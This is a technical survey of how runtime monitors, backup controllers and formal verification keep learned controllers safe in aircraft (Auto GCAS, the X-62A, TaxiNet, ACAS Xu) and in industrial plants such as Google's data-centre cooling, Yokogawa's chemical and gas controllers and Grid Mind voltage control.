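The monitor relies on the model of the car. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car travels another 10 m before it slows, so it needs 50 m to stop and the correct function is *h* = *d* − 0.5*v* − *v*²/(2*b*). A monitor that ignored the delay would command full braking at 40 m, but the car would begin to slow only at 30 m and would hit the wall at 10 m/s. Weaker brakes, with *b* = 4, would also raise the stopping distance to 50 m, or 60 m with the delay. Runtime assurance removes the need to trust the complex controller, but engineers must still know the plant's delays and the strength of its actuators, as they must for the adaptive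 controllers that followed the X-15.

There is rarely a formula for an aircraft's *h*, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state the requested action would produce, much as in rollout. It allows the action if the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as level circling. Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulation can find more safe states but is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

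An overcautious safe set is also a problem, because it keeps the complex controller from doing harmless things. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that a Simplex system can let the complex controller operate only within the region of attraction that engineers have certified for the backup. The paper's design switches safely among several backup controllers and builds the safe region for the current context while the system runs. In mobile-robot tests, it stayed safe under injected faults and shielded a controller that had learned by copying another.

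### Auto GCAS and the human pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected F-16 fighters in operation since 2014. The untrusted controller in this case is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

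On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. It continually predicts the manoeuvre's path and compares it with a map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path would touch the buffer, the system takes over, then hands control back once the aircraft is clear. This method needs an accurate position and map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS gets them from GPS and a digital terrain database.

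Three-quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count is an estimate, but there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash when the jet was diving and the pilot was unconscious.

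Testing before deployment covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this record is still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560 recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate such a rate directly, which is a strong reason for keeping the trusted part simple enough to analyse.

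The designers ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery counts as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

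That limit has no obvious equivalent for a learned controller, which has no built-in estimate of when it would have pulled up anyway. The saves also do not directly predict how well a monitor would work around a learned controller, because a monitor's results depend on how often it has to act. If a monitor prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions, a pilot who would otherwise hit the ground once in 100,000 flying hours would do so once in 5 million hours. With a learned controller that would otherwise crash once in 10 hours, the same monitor would leave one crash every 500 hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

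### AI pilots on the X-62A

The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School has put learned controllers in the same position on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In late 2022 the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave AI programs control of the jet. A system of "safety trips" that engineers had proven in the late 1990s protected it. The Air Current reports that these monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every flight test with the AI had therefore counted as low risk.

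The protection was useful because the programs had learned in simulators. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI taught itself dogfighting in billions of simulations that lacked rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added those rules before the real flights. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI, but the automatic trips are a separate mechanism, so this does not show how often, if ever,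 the trips activated.

This is a field test in which the final backup is a person. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic one, and the same jet has flown a candidate. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails that they tested over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot was flying, with instructions to attack the limits on purpose. The monitor simulates a level 180-degree turn and computes *h* from how close that turn would come to the limits. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

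command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup,  *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

The positive number *β* sets how abruptly the mixture changes. *λ* is near 0 when the aircraft is far from every limit, so the pilot flies freely. It reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points. It kept the jet between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and turned it away from a virtual boundary while the pilot tried to roll towards it. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The monitor had kept the commanded force within the limit, but its model reduced the more complicated real actuators to a single simple lag. The same kind of omission invalidated the stability proofs for adaptive control, although here it caused only a small overshoot. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and airspeed,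 and the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests.

The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because the mix of pilot and backup commands kept shifting back and forth. Researchers disagree about which designs have this problem. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid back-and-forth commands with Simplex switching and say that barrier filters eliminate them, whereas Jäger and colleagues attribute them to filters that solve an optimisation problem at each step. Guardrails neither switches nor optimises, yet the aircraft still oscillated. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but preferred to leave the pilot more control.

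An earlier simulation, described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), came closer to the case of an AI pilot. A monitor supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold altitude, heading and speed in a detailed model of the X-62A, and the monitor steered the simulated jet around another aircraft. In 2026 an AI agent used data from an operational sensor to fly 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel test programme in April concerned enhanced safety protocols, and ExecutiveGov reports that both programmes were meant to show that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding limits set by its users.

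### When a neural network supplies the measurement

An aircraft's distance from a painted line on the ground is harder to measure than its speed or acceleration, which conventional instruments measure well. Boeing has built an experimental taxiing system that estimates this distance with a neural network called TaxiNet. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway or taxiway ahead. From each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to it in degrees, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers. A similar taxiing system in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable values, but the network acts as a sensor, passing its estimates to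 a classical controller of a kind used for a century.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) searched for violations in a flight simulator by varying the conditions and the aircraft's starting position. In many tests the aircraft began up to 8 m off the line and had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m and stay there. The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in some it left the runway. Retraining the network on what the search found removed several kinds of failure, but such a search cannot show that none remain.

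A monitor that calculated *h* from TaxiNet's estimates would be of little use against these failures. If the network estimated that the aircraft was half a metre from the line when it was really 3 m away, the controller would steer wrongly and the monitor would not detect the error. A known limit on the error would solve the problem. In the braking example, if the measured distance may be up to 3 m too long, the monitor can keep 3 m in reserve. If the measured speed may be 19 m/s when the true speed is 20, it needs another 3.9 m. But nobody has proved such a limit for every image that a runway camera might record. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the same point about light, weather and camera defects, and treats modelling the camera and the network as the main challenge in analysing the whole loop.

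Collins Aerospace built a monitor for Boeing's system that gets its measurements from other sources. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three conventional estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity over time. A conventional image-processing program finds the line by its edges, corrects the GPS position, and takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate. If neither is available, an inertial system adds up measured accelerations. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down is often better than halting on a runway. It shortens the stopping distance, to a quarter if the speed halves, and gives the estimates time to improve.

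To test the monitor, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, a simple case of distribution shift. In both demonstrations, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because these tests covered only two staged defects, they show that the design can work but not how often it would miss a failure or stop an aircraft needlessly.

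The substitute measurements also contain errors. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity would use up the whole 1.5 m allowance in 30 seconds, so the GPS estimate depends on regular corrections from the image-processing program. That program also needs a clear view of the line, and glare or worn paint could cause errors in both the program and the network at the same time. More generally, Cofer questioned whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They can for ground-collision avoidance, using a map, GPS and one manoeuvre. But when only vision can provide the information a task needs, an independent monitor may require a second vision system that is as hard to verify as the first.

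Another approach is to work out what the network must get right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* removes TaxiNet from a model of the system and calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can then check these assumptions while the aircraft is moving. The assumptions are more precise than a general demand for accuracy, but they come from a coarse model in which the aircraft's position takes only a few values.

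### What engineers proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification is meant to remove the need for a monitor by proving that the network itself behaves correctly. Its standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in very large tables, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in much less memory. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

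*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) counts about 50 safety-related properties that researchers have verified for these networks. One is that a network should not raise an alert about an intruder that is distant and much slower. In the benchmark version, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The proof puts an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict", where a low score is good, for every combination of inputs in those ranges. Testing could not cover all these combinations because there are infinitely many.

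Each such proof covers a single decision, but a series of decisions that all satisfy their properties can still result in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) tried to prove the whole loop safe. Its method rounds the inputs to a grid, so the network behaves like a large lookup table, and then works backwards from collisions to find every state that could lead to one. The proof failed because the original network allowed near mid-air collisions in many scenarios, even with perfect sensors and perfect manoeuvring. The method did prove the rounded version safe in a more limited set of scenarios.

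Engineers also checked a collision avoidance network that Boeing trained by reinforcement learning. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 m away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Collins put a monitor around this network as well. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and chooses between the network's plan and one from a conventional planner.

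None of these methods transfers easily to the taxiing network, partly because its input is so much larger. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, whereas ACAS Xu takes five. The input is also harder to specify, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of a runway the way an engineer can define "distant and much slower" as a range of speeds and distances. Cofer therefore suggested that regulators could soon approve small networks with a few well-defined inputs, even for critical functions, but that approval of large vision networks would take longer.

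### Standards and laws

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the values inside a neural network. This gives aviation regulators a particular reason to be interested in verified monitors, which let engineers argue that any unintended behaviour in the network will not affect the aircraft's safety.

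In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, a practice based on this argument. The first version used the Simplex pattern for uncrewed aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the 2021 version also allows filters that adjust commands gradually. ASTM standards are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them. According to Cofer's 2020 presentation, the goal is to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration to let manufacturers with such a monitor keep changing the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. This is attractive to manufacturers that retrain their software often, but it assumes that each new version will trigger the monitor about as rarely as the last.

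The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more than a monitor. Its guidance on machine learning, issued as a draft in February 2023 and in a fuller edition in March 2024, also sets objectives for the training data, the learning process and the conditions of use. Monitoring the output and falling back on a conventional system is one way to deal with the remaining risk. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not yet more autonomous systems. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the agency to work out what the rules should require.

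For other infrastructure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published joint principles in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to let large language models make those decisions, and to build in failsafes so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. The principles are not legally binding. They call for a fallback but do not require proof that it can recover the plant from whatever state the AI has left it in.

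The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its detailed duties do not apply directly to civil aircraft, which have their own safety law, and it exempts military systems entirely. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and, where appropriate, interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An aircraft can halt safely while taxiing but not in flight, and a power grid cannot halt safely when it has to keep supplying its customers. Stopping the AI that controls a flying aircraft or such a grid is safe only if another controller can take over.

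Article 15 lets providers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and requires them to address "feedback loops" in systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Here the phrase means biased outputs that return as inputs to later operation, which is narrower than feedback in control theory. A learned controller with frozen settings would fall outside that requirement, even though it acts through feedback. Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

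## Learned control of cooling systems and gas processing

Learned controllers now run equipment at a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and in 2018 Google gave one direct control of cooling in several of its data centres. Temperatures and liquid levels in these facilities usually change over minutes or hours, whereas an aircraft can leave its safe set in seconds. Engineers therefore have time to notice a bad decision and go back to the old controls. These systems have long operating records, but nearly all of the records come from the companies that built or bought the controllers.

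### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that advised data-centre staff on how to set fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. DeepMind said the system cut the cooling bill by 40 per cent, though the saving for a whole site was smaller because cooling uses only part of a data centre's electricity. Staff decided whether to follow each recommendation. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that staff learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found its advice took too much effort to carry out. Google then let the system act by itself. In MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind called this the first deployment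 of an autonomous industrial control system on such a scale.

Gamble and Gao measured the energy used per unit of cooling and compared it with the period before AI control. The improvement was 12 per cent at the launch of direct control and about 30 per cent nine months later. They credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The seasons are another possible cause. The published curve is a trailing twelve-month average that runs from September 2017 to July 2018. If it included only periods of direct control, the first points reflected late summer and the later ones included a whole winter. One of Google's operators said the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. Gamble and Gao compared the system only with its own past, and not with a similar data centre left on the old controls, which would have helped to separate the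 two causes.

Google restricted the direct controller to a narrower range of settings, and the two figures may use different baselines. The drop from 40 to 30 per cent therefore does not show that people did better than the automatic system.

### The five-minute cycle

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in much more detail. That version controlled chiller plants, which cool water and pump it around large buildings, at two commercial sites. It used the same five-minute cycle as Google's system.

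The controller first reads the sensors. At the commercial sites it used 50 of the 176 available readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 settings. For each candidate, ten neural networks trained from different random starting points predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits. The controller uses the spread among the ten predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

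Suppose that the chilled water must not exceed 7.0 °C and that the networks make these predictions for three candidates.

| Candidate | Power (kW) | Water temperature (°C) | Temperature plus spread | Power plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 6.8 ± 0.1 | 6.9 | 410 |
| B | 390 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.2 | 6.9 | 430 |
| C | 370 ± 5 | 6.9 ± 0.3 | 7.2 | 375 |

The controller discards C because it might break the limit, and chooses A over B because B's low power use is too uncertain. In 5 per cent of cycles the controller explores, and uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour. B then scores 350 and A scores 390. The lower score is better, so the controller is more likely to try B and learn how much power it uses.

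An action goes through two sets of checks before it takes effect. In the data centres, the AI checked it against limits the operators had written, and the local control system then checked it against its own. The commercial system had to satisfy 59 constraints on its settings, and the building's existing control software could still modify an action it classified as unsafe. Most of the settings are targets, such as a water temperature, which conventional controllers inside the equipment then act to reach.

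If the AI breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, or finds no permitted action, control returns to the ordinary rules. Staff can also switch the AI off at any time. Google designed the handover to be gradual so that changing controllers would not disturb the plant. This fallback is a form of runtime assurance, but it relies on operating experience with the ordinary rules, not on a proof that they can recover the plant from every state. Luo and colleagues state that the limits on future temperatures and flows hold only if the networks' predictions are correct.

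The method closely resembles rollout, but uses neural networks fitted to the plant's records instead of a simulator. It also resembles model predictive control, which has caused some disagreement over what to call it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their method reinforcement learning and describe the data-centre algorithm as similar.

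### Why a slow plant is forgiving

Suppose a chilled-water loop holds 40 cubic metres of water and the buildings put 2,800 kilowatts of heat into it. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 168 megajoules. If poor settings from the AI left the chillers 5 per cent short of the cooling needed, the water would warm by one degree in 20 minutes, and the rooms would warm later still. A controller running on a five-minute cycle could adjust the settings four times in those 20 minutes. But if the chillers stopped, the water would warm by one degree a minute, which is too fast for a five-minute cycle, so local controls have to handle sudden failures.

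The slow response also makes delay less harmful than in the governor example, where the frequency could change completely between steps. Luo and colleagues' controller had to decide within a minute of its measurements, and a delay of up to a minute matters little when the water takes 20 minutes to drift by a degree.

Actions with long-lasting effects were harder to handle. The chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to predict whether the remaining chillers would meet demand for the next two hours. The team wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the neural networks, which then needed to predict only 15 minutes ahead. They left the chillers' rotation order, which can change only every few weeks, out of the experiment.

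### Alternating days at two commercial sites

The two sites were a university chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each, Luo and colleagues alternated daily for three months between the learned controller and a rule-based one from Trane, which supplied the building controls. They discarded data from the two hours after each switch to reduce carry-over, and compared the controllers only over hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building, and stayed within its limits about as often as the rule-based one.

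This is a much better comparison than Google's before-and-after figure because both controllers faced nearly the same weather and the same ageing equipment. The baseline was also respectable, since Trane had already tuned its rules. Luo and colleagues infer that an average plant would probably save more. They may be right, but the owner of such a plant could get some of those savings by tuning the rules.

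The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, and smallest when the machines were working near capacity and left the controller few choices. To calculate the averages, Luo and colleagues weighted each category by the hours spent in it, not by the energy used. This can overstate the total saving if the controllers' differences are averaged as percentages. For example, if a plant spends half its time drawing 200 kW, where the AI saves 20 per cent, and half drawing 800 kW, where it saves 5 per cent, the average saving is 12.5 per cent, but electricity use falls by only 8 per cent. The trials also took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they do not give a figure for a full year.

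The cumulative saving at one site grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues offer more data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons, but had no time to test them separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reasonably treats the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

### When old data teach the wrong lesson

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the controller had to learn from operating records. Most of these were produced under the old rules, which were deterministic and kept many settings constant, so the records contained little information about what those settings did. The first networks predicted energy use well from the weather and load, but their predictions did not depend on the actions. A controller that chooses actions by their predicted effects cannot use such a model.

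This is the same lack of excitation that caused problems in adaptive flight control, and an ordinary accuracy score did not reveal it. The engineers therefore tested whether the networks predicted relationships they already knew. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one when the load is about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. They used the combined test results to decide which version to install. Choosing the inputs by hand helped, even though it sometimes made the networks' overall predictions less accurate. The team also trained on data from days when the AI was in control and discarded the older data, which was about ten times as large. They could let the controller experiment in this way because the cooling plant responded slowly.

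Sensor recalibration caused another problem. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the pipe and saved energy. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would put the main pipe 2 °F over the limit. Luo and colleagues' controller retrained every day, which would help it adjust, but its first decisions after the correction would still rely on the old relationship between the two sensors. Their data showed sudden jumps when staff recalibrated sensors, as well as slow changes when dirt built up in heat exchangers.

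### Two valves at a Japanese chemical plant

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa gave a learned controller a more direct role at a plant in Yokkaichi, then owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant had tried to use its existing control software to operate the two valves involved but failed, so staff adjusted them by hand.

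Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a form of reinforcement learning that the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then checked its behaviour against past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Operators at first entered the recommended valve positions themselves. The AI controlled the valves directly only after these steps, for 35 days in January and February 2022. This sequence lets engineers find differences between the simulator and the real plant before the controller can do any harm, but it slows the introduction of the system. The project took a year and a half.

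The AI took over two valves from the operators, but the plant's existing protections remained. Yokogawa's conventional control system, CENTUM VP, continued to monitor and control pressures, flows and temperatures throughout the process. Interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, stayed active, and the control system worked alongside emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, several of them called a manager to ask whether they should, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

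The controller went back into service after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant formally adopted it in March 2023 after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems in that time, although outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and a 40 per cent fall in steam use compared with manual control. A footnote limits the steam figure to steam used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a fifth of the column's steam use, the total would have fallen by 8 per cent. The comparison is also with earlier manual operation rather than a trial in which people and the AI took turns.

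Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the controller handled changes to the plant. In its 2023 announcement, the company cites the continued use of the same control model after plant modifications as a sign of robustness. In the later interview with plant staff, it says that a new version, revised with data from the first test, went into use in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both could be true if the plant changed again later, but Yokogawa doesn't say which version ran when, which makes the robustness claim harder to judge.

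A year without trouble is good evidence that the system works in ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if serious faults occurred three times a year on average, about 5 per cent of years would have none. Yokogawa does not report how often the interlocks acted, which would give earlier warning that the controller was nearing its limits.

### Acid gas removal at Fadhili

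In October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several FKDPP controllers were working together at the Fadhili gas plant. Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. The plant removes both by bringing the gas into contact with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb them. Steam then heats the solution to drive off the absorbed gases so it can be reused. Circulating too little solution leaves impurities in the product, while circulating too much wastes steam and pumping power.

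Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less power use, and much less manual intervention. As in Japan, the controllers trained in a simulator. Yokogawa introduced them section by section in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing CENTUM VP system to use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the safety and interlock functions remained intact.

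These figures are much harder to assess than those of Luo and colleagues. Yokogawa does not say what period or method of control it compared them with, how long the measurements lasted, or how pure the gas was. Purity matters because a plant can always save amine and steam by leaving more impurities in the gas. The companies said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* says the same and gives the same numbers.

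Engineer Live also states that FKDPP needs no predefined model and can handle situations outside its training. The first claim is true only of the algorithm, since Yokogawa had to model the plant to build the simulator. Yokogawa makes the second claim more cautiously, saying that its controllers can handle new situations "to a certain extent".

Yokogawa is nevertheless turning the method into an ordinary product. Yokogawa (2026) announced a new version of CENTUM, on sale in Japan from 19 November 2026, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. This will make learned control available to plants that would never have commissioned a special project, and many of them may have less staff time for the long checks done at Yokkaichi.

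### Would predictive control have done as well?

None of these savings was measured against well-tuned model predictive control. Google compared its system with past performance, Luo and colleagues compared theirs with rule-based control, and the comparison at Yokkaichi was with manual operation. Model predictive control is the established advanced method in refineries and chemical plants, and would be the natural alternative for an owner who wants to save energy.

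Steadier control saves material, which could also explain the results at Fadhili. Suppose the treated gas may contain at most 4 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide. If the level swings by 2 either way, the operator has to aim for 2. With a controller that reduces the swings to 0.5, the operator can aim for 3.5, which takes less amine and steam. Yokogawa itself says that advanced process control lets plants run closer to their limits. But it argues that such methods cope poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in material and changes in machinery. The failed attempts at Yokkaichi support this for one column, but Yokogawa has not published details of them, so it is unclear how good the predictive model was.

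For cooling, learned and predictive controllers may save similar amounts of power. At the commercial sites, the learned controller found that running the cooling towers harder supplied colder water to the chillers and reduced the total power. The rules had kept this water temperature fixed. Suppose a plant uses 500 kW at the best temperature, and its power rises by 2 kW times the square of the distance from that temperature in degrees. A fixed setting 6 degrees away uses 572 kW. A learned controller that comes within 1 degree uses 502 kW, a saving of 12 per cent. A predictive controller with a cruder model that comes within 2 degrees uses 508 kW, a saving of 11 per cent. Power changes little near the best temperature, so most of the saving comes from adjusting the temperature at all.

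The stronger argument for learning is that it avoids the work of modelling each building. Luo and colleagues point out that predictive control needs a detailed physical model, which someone has to develop, validate and maintain for every building. Their controller didn't need one, but its engineers had to clean the data, select the inputs, write tests and negotiate dozens of constraints with facility managers who had never had to state them mathematically. Some constraints conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, though checking the data went faster at the second site. To compare the work each approach takes, their experiment could be repeated with a predictive controller in place of Trane's rules, with the engineers recording the hours they spent on each controller.

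## Learned voltage control in Jiangsu and New England

The voltage on a power grid can change much faster than the temperature in a cooling plant, and a mistake can cut off millions of customers. A research group funded by State Grid Corporation of China trained a voltage controller called Grid Mind, and in November 2019 its engineers installed a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province. One of them, Di Shi, later tested similar controllers with staff of ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States. Both projects' published results come from calculations on models of the grid, not from live control.

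### Reactive power and the voltage band

Manufacturers design electrical equipment for a particular voltage. If the voltage is too high, it can damage insulation, so protective devices disconnect equipment. If it is too low, lines must carry more current to deliver the same power, which wastes energy and can pull the voltage down further. Operators therefore keep the voltage at every bus (a point where lines, generators and customers connect) within a band, often 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value.

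The main means of doing this is reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store energy and return it within each cycle, so some power flows back and forth without doing useful work. Capacitors supply this reactive power, coils absorb it, and generators can do either. For a power plant at the end of a line, the voltage is roughly

*v* = *v*₀ + *rp* + *xq*

Here *v*₀ is the voltage without the plant, *p* is the ordinary (active) power it supplies, *q* is its reactive power, and *r* and *x* are the line's resistance and reactance. On high-voltage lines *x* is much larger than *r*, so reactive power affects the voltage more than active power does.

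If *r* is 0.01 and *x* is 0.1, a solar plant that supplies 1 unit of active power while absorbing 0.3 units of reactive power lowers the voltage by 0.02. If both its output and its absorption halve, it lowers the voltage by only 0.01, so the voltage rises by 1 per cent, or 4 kV on a 400 kV grid.

This effect contributed to the blackout of 28 April 2025, in which more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish renewable plants kept their reactive power proportional to their output. When output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Plants then disconnected because of the high voltage, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further. More than 2.5 GW of generation went offline in about 78 seconds. Operators had large coils that could have absorbed reactive power, but did not have time to connect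 them by hand. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the official investigation's finding that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control".

Grids normally control voltage in layers. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes three layers that France, Italy and China have used. Regulators at individual generators respond within seconds to hold the local voltage. A regional controller adjusts the reactive power in its zone over several minutes to hold the voltage at selected "pilot" buses. A central optimisation runs every 15 minutes to several hours and sets the target voltages for the pilot buses to reduce losses while keeping the grid within its limits. The upper layers rely on an accurate model of the whole grid, and operators still make many adjustments by hand.

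ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, said that the remedies recommended after the blackout could already be deployed with existing technology. Spain began applying one of them in March 2026, when its grid operator started sending renewable plants voltage targets in real time. More than 50 installations were taking part, according to pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026). This is ordinary feedback and needs no learning. The case for a learned controller is that it might coordinate many generators better or faster than the upper layers do now.

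### How Grid Mind chose its actions

In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Diao, Wang and colleagues introduced Grid Mind on a standard test grid with 14 buses and five generators. The controller took bus voltages and line power flows as inputs. It chose a voltage target for each generator from five values between 0.95 and 1.05, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. A neural network estimated the future reward of each combination, and the controller picked the one with the highest estimate.

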